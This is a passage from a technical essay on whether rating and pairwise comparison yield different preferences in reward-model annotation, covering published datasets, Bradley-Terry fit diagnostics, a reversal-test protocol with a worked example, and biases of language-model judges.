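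They also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges then decided, by comparing or by rating, whether each pick beat a reply from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points over an unselected reply, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When the judges rated, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

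If ratings and comparisons differed only in random error, a reward model would have no special advantage when people judged in the mode it was trained on. The results show slight signs of such an advantage, but the 0.7-point difference under ratings could easily be due to chance. The model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many answers to learn from (46,500 versus 24,600). It may have been the better model overall, and the 7-point scale may have been too coarse to show it.

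### When the same people rate and compare

When everyone answers in both modes, differences between people cannot explain a disagreement between the modes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a public dataset of this kind in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two replies, scored each reply on five qualities including helpfulness, and then stated which reply was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both replies.

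The two modes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall preference for one reply. These preferences are not reversals, because replies of slightly different quality can get the same score on a five-point scale.

The procedure made reversals unlikely. Annotators scored the replies while looking at both, then compared them immediately, so they could easily make their answers match. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, by contrast, chose between bets first and later priced each one separately. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart, which probably raised the correlation further. This filtering removes outliers but not any tendency that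 most annotators share.

Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. The second reply scored higher on helpfulness in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. Because the gap is almost the same in both modes, it is not a response-mode effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger language models may have written more of the second replies.

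They also trained some reward models only on helpfulness scores and others only on comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known winners. The best models of each kind got 93.0% and 92.7%, respectively, so response mode made little difference to accuracy on that test. But a small bias that matters only when two replies are close could easily leave such a score unchanged.

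### Text and speech

Changing how people receive the replies can also alter their judgements, but this is separate from the response mode. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 PRISM prompts with two replies each and randomly assigned participants to read the replies or hear them in a synthetic voice. Both groups scored each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider, then chose one of the two or called a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each reply had about nine scores in each group.

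The reply with the higher average score was the same in text and speech for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Some of this disagreement must be random, since an average of nine scores is imprecise. The reliability of the averages was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech, where 1 means no random error. If the differences between paired replies were equally reliable and roughly normally distributed, random error alone would leave about 78% agreement. The differences are probably less reliable than the averages, but Broukhim and colleagues also found statistical evidence that the effect of speech varied between prompts. Speech did not consistently favour the first or second reply, as expected, because the replies were numbered arbitrarily.

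People scored the second reply they encountered 2.6 points higher, with no detectable difference between text and speech. They also scored longer replies higher in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger in text. A reward model trained on judgements of text might therefore reward length more than one trained on judgements of speech. These results don't show how much of the preference for length is an error, since longer replies may contain more useful information.

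The study also compared ratings with choices. When people who read the replies chose a winner, their scores for the two replies differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for people who listened. When people called a tie, the scores differed by less than 4 points in both groups. A developer who uses a single cut-off to convert ratings into choices would therefore misclassify some choices in at least one group, and this error could look like a disagreement between response modes.

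The experiment cannot show that rating and comparing favour different kinds of reply, because everyone rated before choosing and the main contrast was between text and speech. However, its public data contain both ratings and choices from the same person, so they could be used to look for reversals, where someone chooses a reply they rated lower.

### Which datasets allow a test

No one appears to have published a count of preference datasets with repeated items or two response modes. Ghafouri and colleagues state that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items, alternative wordings or timing information, and that annotators rarely score the same output twice. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same people had scored similar prompts.

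| Data | Repeated answers from one person | Response modes |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as Ghafouri and colleagues used it | A few identical items | Ratings |
| PluriHarms | Similar prompts only | Ratings |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Ratings and comparisons, from different people |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Ratings and comparisons, from the same people |
| Broukhim and colleagues | No | Ratings and comparisons, from the same people |

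None of them combines repeated answers with two response modes, as Birnbaum's true-and-error models require.

Collecting repeats need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250 to the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat so that people do not just remember their first answer.

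## Applying the reversal tests to learned reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends checking pairwise accuracy, calibration and the behaviour of the language model trained on the reward. Pairwise accuracy is how often the reward model gives the preferred reply the higher score. When a reward model is well calibrated, choices it predicts with 70% probability occur 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

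A wrong reward can do well on accuracy and calibration while the true one does badly. In the earlier example where choosing added 2 to the $-bet, the learner inferred that the P-bet's reward minus the $-bet's was −1.5, when the true difference was +0.5. The inferred reward predicts 81.8% of the person's new choices, with a log loss of 0.475 and perfect calibration. The true reward predicts 18.2% of them, with a log loss of 0.883.

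Adding features to a reward model raises the same question. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that structured features increased the pairwise accuracy of several reward models by about 7–11%, to 0.83 for the best one. The features clearly help predict which reply people pick, but accuracy would also rise if the features captured a bias in how people pick.

### Fit diagnostics for comparisons

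*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) uses more detailed diagnostics to check rankings of language models. Twenty language models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, an eight-category test for chat models, and four paraphrases of each question. Two judge models, GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, then compared every pair of replies to the same prompt. Each category produced 50 sets of 190 comparisons, and the researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry score per language model to them.

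Let W_ij be the number of times model i beat model j, counting a tie as half a win for each, and let N_ij be the number of comparisons between them. The observed win rate is q_ij = W_ij/N_ij, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts p_ij. In their standard forms, three of the diagnostics are

normalised deviance = (2/df) × Σ [W_ij ln(q_ij/p_ij) + W_ji ln((1 − q_ij)/(1 − p_ij))]

standardised residual = (W_ij − N_ij p_ij) / √(N_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij))

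cyclic residual = Σ w_ij [y_ij − (u_i − u_j)]² / Σ w_ij y_ij²

The sums run over all pairs. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of pairs minus the number of free scores, here 190 − 19 = 171. Deviance measures the overall gap between observed and predicted win rates, and its normalised value should be close to 1 if the model is right. A standardised residual measures the gap for one pair.

In the cyclic residual, y_ij is the observed advantage of i over j, such as the log-odds of winning, and w_ij is a weight such as N_ij. The scores u fit the advantages as closely as possible. The residual is 0 if the advantages add up, as when A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and A leads C by 2. It is 1 for a pure cycle, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A by equal amounts.

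The last diagnostic uses comparisons that played no part in the fit:

held-out loss = −(1/N) × Σ [W_ij ln p_ij + W_ji ln(1 − p_ij)]

Here W_ij and N include only the held-out comparisons. Huang, Sun and Yang calculate the same loss using the raw win rates from the training data instead of p_ij. If the Bradley-Terry loss is higher, a single set of scores does not capture a pattern that recurs in new data.

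| Diagnostic | Warning |
|---|---|
| Normalised deviance | At least 1.5, and significant at the 5% level |
| Standardised residuals | One of at least 3 in size, or more than 10% above 2 |
| Cyclic residual | At least 0.20 |
| Held-out loss | At least 0.02 higher than with raw win rates |

One warning counts as possible misspecification and two or more as likely misspecification. A single warning is weak evidence because, ignoring ties, a correct model with 190 pairs would produce a residual of 3 or more by chance in roughly a third of data sets. The held-out check is much less sensitive. For evenly matched models, the predictions would have to be off from the true win rates by about 10 percentage points to raise the loss by 0.02.

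With all the comparisons included, GPT-5's answers showed likely misspecification in two of the eight categories and possible misspecification in two more. M-Prometheus's answers showed possible misspecification in three. Huang, Sun and Yang then kept only the half of the comparison sets with the fewest cycles, and no category showed likely misspecification. Part of this improvement comes from the selection itself, since they chose the sets for consistency before testing them for it.

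They warn that the diagnostics measure internal consistency and compatibility with a single set of scores, not systematic judge bias. A judge with a stable preference for a position, a style or long replies can still give answers that fit together. In their own data, greater consistency did not guarantee closer agreement with human votes. Comparisons often contained fewer cycles when they sampled new replies to the original questions instead of paraphrasing the questions. But the rankings from GPT-5's judgements were then about twice as far from a public leaderboard based on human votes (0.121 compared with 0.056, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed).

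### Why some effects leave no misfit

Whether a fit diagnostic can detect an effect depends on how much of the effect the scores can reproduce. Yan splits any extra influence on the comparisons into a part that differences between scores could reproduce and a remainder. The data can determine the size of the influence only from the remainder.

An effect tied to the option itself, such as a preference for long replies, leaves no remainder, so none of the four diagnostics can detect it.

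In Yan's simulation, the lower-numbered item always had the advantage, a pattern that scores can only partly reproduce. Suppose 20 items are equally good and the lower-numbered item in each pair gains 1 in log-odds. The least-squares scores then run from +0.95 for the first item to −0.95 for the last. They account for 70% of the squared advantages and leave a cyclic residual of 0.30, which is enough to trigger the warning. The diagnostics can therefore detect the effect, but the scores have already absorbed most of it.

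As the number of items grows, the share left over approaches one third, and the scores still range from almost +1 to almost −1. This is why Yan found that the error did not shrink with more items. An analyst who dismisses the warning as harmless noise would publish a ranking that reflects the numbering.

Misfit can also have causes unrelated to bias. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that the logistic curve linking reward differences to choice rates may have the wrong shape. The method alternates between updating the scores and fitting a non-decreasing curve to the observed win rates, with the constraint that swapping two options swaps their probabilities. The fitted curve can therefore correct the general relationship between reward and reliability but cannot represent a preference for whichever option comes first.

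The following table lists the tests needed for different effects.

| Effect | Example | Trace within one response mode | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option feature, in every mode | Annotators favour long replies when rating and comparing | None if the reward model can represent the feature | None that uses only these answers |
| Option feature, in one mode | Pricing inflates $-bets, but choosing does not | None if the reward model can represent the feature | The same people answer in both modes |
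| Presentation order | The reply shown first gains | Little if the order is balanced but unrecorded | Swap the order and compare the answers |
| Uneven noise | Some replies or annotators produce more erratic answers | The reward may absorb it | Repeat the questions and compare disagreement between groups |

A feature that people overvalue in every mode is the hardest case, because finding it requires some outside knowledge of what the feature is worth. For example, a developer could lengthen replies with repetition that adds no information and check whether annotators prefer the padded replies. Berg and colleagues did something similar when they set the values of bets in advance.

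### A protocol for two response modes

To apply the reversal tests to language models, a developer first has to decide what replaces the P-bet and the $-bet. If the suspected effect concerns length, the shorter reply in each pair replaces the P-bet and the longer one replaces the $-bet. Choosing the shorter reply but rating the longer one higher is then a standard reversal, and the opposite is a non-standard one. The developer has to fix this definition before looking at the answers, because testing 20 unrelated features at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

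The pairs also need to separate the feature from quality. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM in which one reply names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, while the other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may have changed. The annotator preferred the second reply, which is both more accurate and longer. Researchers could not tell from such pairs alone whether length influences people.

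The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the feature and the direction of the expected effect in advance.
2. Have the same annotators compare and rate the same pairs in separate sessions. Half of them compare first and half rate first, and the order of the replies varies.
3. Repeat some of the pairs in each mode, well after their first showing.
4. Estimate the error rate in each mode from the repeats.
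5. Use these rates to predict the numbers of agreements and reversals, and compare them with the observed numbers.
6. Fit a reward model to one mode and test whether the named feature predicts its residuals in the other.

Separate sessions make it harder for annotators to match their answers than it was in the study by Wang and colleagues.

For step 4, if a fraction d of repeated answers disagree, the error rate is

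(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The example below keeps the earlier error rates of r = 0.10 for comparisons and s = 0.25 for ratings, which correspond to disagreement rates of 18% and 37.5%. The only remaining unknown in Lichtenstein and Slovic's model is p, the share of cases in which the annotator truly prefers the shorter reply.

### A worked example

Suppose 400 pairs produce 280 agreements between the modes, 90 standard reversals and 30 non-standard ones. With r and s fixed at 0.10 and 0.25, the four probabilities are

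- shorter reply chosen and rated higher: 0.025 + 0.65p
- standard reversal: 0.075 + 0.15p
- non-standard reversal: 0.225 − 0.15p
- longer reply chosen and rated higher: 0.675 − 0.65p

Maximum likelihood gives p = 0.729.

| Answers | Observed | Predicted | (Observed − predicted)² / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reply chosen and rated higher | 192 | 199.6 | 0.29 |
| Standard reversal | 90 | 73.7 | 3.58 |
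| Non-standard reversal | 30 | 46.3 | 5.71 |
| Longer reply chosen and rated higher | 88 | 80.4 | 0.71 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 10.29 |

Four cells with a fixed total and one fitted parameter leave two degrees of freedom. If the random-error model is right, the probability of a chi-square of 10.29 or more is exp(−10.29/2), or 0.006.

McNemar's test would give a chi-square of 30 for the same reversals because it tests them against an even split. Random error alone would produce about 74 standard and 46 non-standard reversals here, which accounts for much of the imbalance. Comparing the majorities would show no reversal, since annotators choose the shorter reply in 70.5% of cases and rate it higher in 55.5%.

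The result depends heavily on the repeats. Without them, the analyst could set r = 0, s = 0.30 and p = 0.705, and the chi-square would be only 1.7. Those values would mean that annotators never make comparison mistakes, which the 18% disagreement rules out.

A significant result rejects a specific model, in which rating errors are equally common whichever reply the annotator prefers. A model with p at about 0.76 reproduces all four counts almost exactly if annotators put the ratings in the wrong order 30% of the time when they prefer the shorter reply and 10% when they prefer the longer one. A tendency to overrate long replies would produce unequal error rates like these, because it makes errors more likely when annotators prefer the shorter reply and less likely when they prefer the longer one. Noise that is larger or more skewed for long replies could also produce them.

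A minority of annotators with stable but opposite rankings in the two modes would explain the counts less well. They would add to the total number of reversals, but random error already predicts exactly 120. Adding such a group with standard reversals lowers the chi-square only to about 5.5, with one degree of freedom.

Repeated ratings can test whether the error rates are uneven. With error rates of 30% and 10%, repeated ratings would disagree in 41% of cases where the annotator chose the shorter reply and 24% where they chose the longer one. With equal error rates, both figures would be 37.5%. The analyst would still need repeated numerical ratings to separate a directional shift from skewed noise, by comparing the medians of those ratings with the values that the choices imply.

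### Signed residuals

Counting reversals uses only the order of the ratings. Step 6 also uses their size. The developer fits a reward model r to the comparisons and then estimates

rating of A − rating of B = a [r(A) − r(B)] + c [x(A) − x(B)] + error

where x is the named feature and a converts units of reward into rating points. If both modes reflect the same reward and r is accurate, c should be zero. A positive c means that ratings favour the feature more than comparisons do.

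For example, suppose the difference in length between paired replies has a standard deviation of 100 words, and the error in the rating differences has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If length is unrelated to the fitted reward, the standard error of c with 400 pairs is 1.2/√400, or 0.06 points per 100 words. An estimate of 0.15 would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero.

An imprecise reward model can produce a positive c even when ratings and comparisons agree perfectly, because length can help predict the part of the true reward that the model missed. Suppose differences in length have a correlation of 0.5 with true differences in reward, and random error makes up 20% of the variance in the fitted differences. Even if the ratings follow the true reward exactly, the regression gives a = 0.75 and c = 0.125, with length and true reward measured in standard deviations.

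To control for this, the developer can run the corresponding logistic regression on held-out comparisons. Any weakness of the reward model should produce roughly the same ratio of c to a for comparisons as for ratings, which is 0.17 in this example. A difference between the two ratios is better evidence of a response-mode effect than c alone.

The developer can also fit the reward to ratings and examine the residuals in comparisons. Whichever mode the reward is fitted to, a discrepancy shows that the modes differ but not which one is right. As with the prices and choices for the two bets, someone still has to assume which mode better reflects what people value, or use other evidence, such as how people respond to replies padded with repetition.

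### Using real annotation data

A limited search found no published study that ran such a test on a reward model. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes close, but it used training labels from a language model and had no repeated answers from which to estimate error rates.

The most obvious practical problem is the number of repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggested repeating 5% of items, which is 20 of the 400 pairs. If 20 repeats in each mode gave the same disagreement rates, and the analysis allowed for the uncertainty in r and s, the probability in the worked example would rise from 0.006 to about 0.05. With 100 repeats in each mode, it would be about 0.02.

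The test also assumes 400 independent cases. If 20 annotators judge 20 pairs each, personal habits make each annotator's answers more alike. A common correction divides the chi-square by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per annotator and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same annotator. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the statistic falls to 5.3 and the probability rises to 0.07. Recruiting more annotators and giving each fewer pairs would reduce the problem but leave fewer answers for estimating each annotator's error rate.

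Differences between annotators can also create a gap between modes even when no annotator has a response-mode effect. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats disagreement between users as noise around a common ranking. One comparison per user is enough to estimate the average choice rate but not the average difference in value, and the option chosen more often can have the lower average value.

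Suppose 80% of annotators prefer reply A by 1 and the other 20% prefer reply B by 5. On average, they value B more by 0.2, and accurate ratings would show this. But A wins 58.6% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model infers that A is better by 0.35. An analyst who compared only the averages would find opposite rankings, even though each person's true ranking is the same in ratings and comparisons. The protocol therefore counts reversals within individuals.

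For the same reason, the regression in step 6 needs a reward estimate for each annotator, or at least for groups of similar annotators. Aiyer and Shao derive one from repeated comparisons. If an annotator picks A in W of d comparisons with B, their formula estimates the reward difference, with β = 1, as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a sum with no terms is zero. Unlike the log-odds of W/d, this stays finite when the annotator always gives the same answer. For a true difference of 1, its average is 0.46 with one comparison, 0.82 with three and 0.93 with five. Stronger preferences need more repeats. Existing data fall well short of this. In January 2024, LM Arena, a website where the public compares replies from different language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each.

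The usual standard errors assume a fixed and fairly small set of parameters, which neural reward models do not have. Frauen and colleagues warn that confidence intervals are generally not valid when an analyst simply inserts a flexible model's predictions into a formula, because errors in the predictions carry over into the result. Their method adds a correction term for these errors. At a minimum, a developer applying the protocol should calculate residuals only for prompts that the reward model has not seen, and repeat the analysis after retraining the model on different samples of annotators.

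Most pairs of replies receive only one comparison, so each observed win rate is either 0 or 1. Deviance and standardised residuals are therefore of little use for checking individual pairs. Huang, Sun and Yang could use these diagnostics because they gave each language model one score per category and pooled its comparisons across questions. For a reward model that scores individual replies, the developer has to group pairs, for instance by the difference in length between the two replies.

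The analyst also needs a rule for breaking ties, especially with short rating scales. Suppose 30% of rating pairs tie and annotators put 10% of the rest in the wrong order. Breaking the ties at random puts half of them in the wrong order, so s becomes 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22. If comparisons force a choice and have a lower error rate, the difference in error rates alone makes one kind of reversal more common than the other. The repeats account for this effect only if the analyst breaks ties independently in each round.

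Alternatively, the analyst can model ties directly. The Davidson model, which Huang, Sun and Yang use as a check on their rankings, adds a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(tie) = ν √(e^r(A) e^r(B)) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B) + ν √(e^r(A) e^r(B))]

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. For two equally good replies, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), or one third when ν = 1. Ties become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so a tie is evidence that the two rewards are close, and breaking ties at random discards that evidence.

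### Using model judges

Language models can answer thousands of questions in both modes, which makes the protocol much easier to run. But repeating a question word for word is useless if the judge always gives the same answer. M-Prometheus ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation from its output, so exact repeats would suggest an error rate of zero. Paraphrasing the instructions is better. In one experiment, Huang, Sun and Yang kept the replies fixed and used five versions of the judging instructions that they considered equivalent.

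Another way to repeat a comparison is to swap the order of the replies, but the disagreements this produces are often not random. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Judge and texts | Same text chosen in both orders | Most similar quarter of pairs | Most different quarter of pairs | Share of inconsistent answers favouring the first text |
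|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, readability | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, readability | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% |

If errors are independent and equally likely in both orders, the two answers should disagree on at most half of the pairs. Gemma-3-4B changed its answer on 78% of the readability pairs when the order was reversed, so random error cannot explain the result. GPT-5.4-mini's overall consistency looks compatible with random error, but nearly all its inconsistent answers favoured the first text in one task and the second text in the other. A position correction estimated on one kind of text could therefore make the results worse on another.

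The table also shows that disagreement is much more common when two texts are similar, whereas the protocol uses a single error rate for all pairs. This may matter less than it seems. Suppose r and s are 0.18 and 0.40 for half of 400 pairs and 0.02 and 0.10 for the other half. Estimates from the repeats would then be about 0.09 and 0.21, which predict 105 reversals, while the true expected number is 110. This gap would rarely cause a false alarm with 400 pairs, but the proportionally larger gap with several thousand pairs could.

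Errors on very different pairs may do more damage than errors on similar ones. Across Brocai and Becker's 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on the most different pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the judge's ranking matched the human one. For overall consistency, the correlation was 0.56 and not statistically significant. Running the reversal test separately for similar and different pairs would show whether a response-mode effect changes only close decisions or also clear ones.

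Some judging systems already combine response modes. Huang, Sun and Yang had M-Prometheus compare each pair of replies in both orders. When the two answers disagreed, it scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the reply with the higher score won. If scoring favours long replies more than comparing does, the final data will contain that preference mainly among the close pairs that scoring decided, and a reward model will be trained on the labels without any record of which mode produced each one. Scoring every reply would take only 20 scores per question on top of the 380 comparisons, and would provide both response modes for all 190 pairs.
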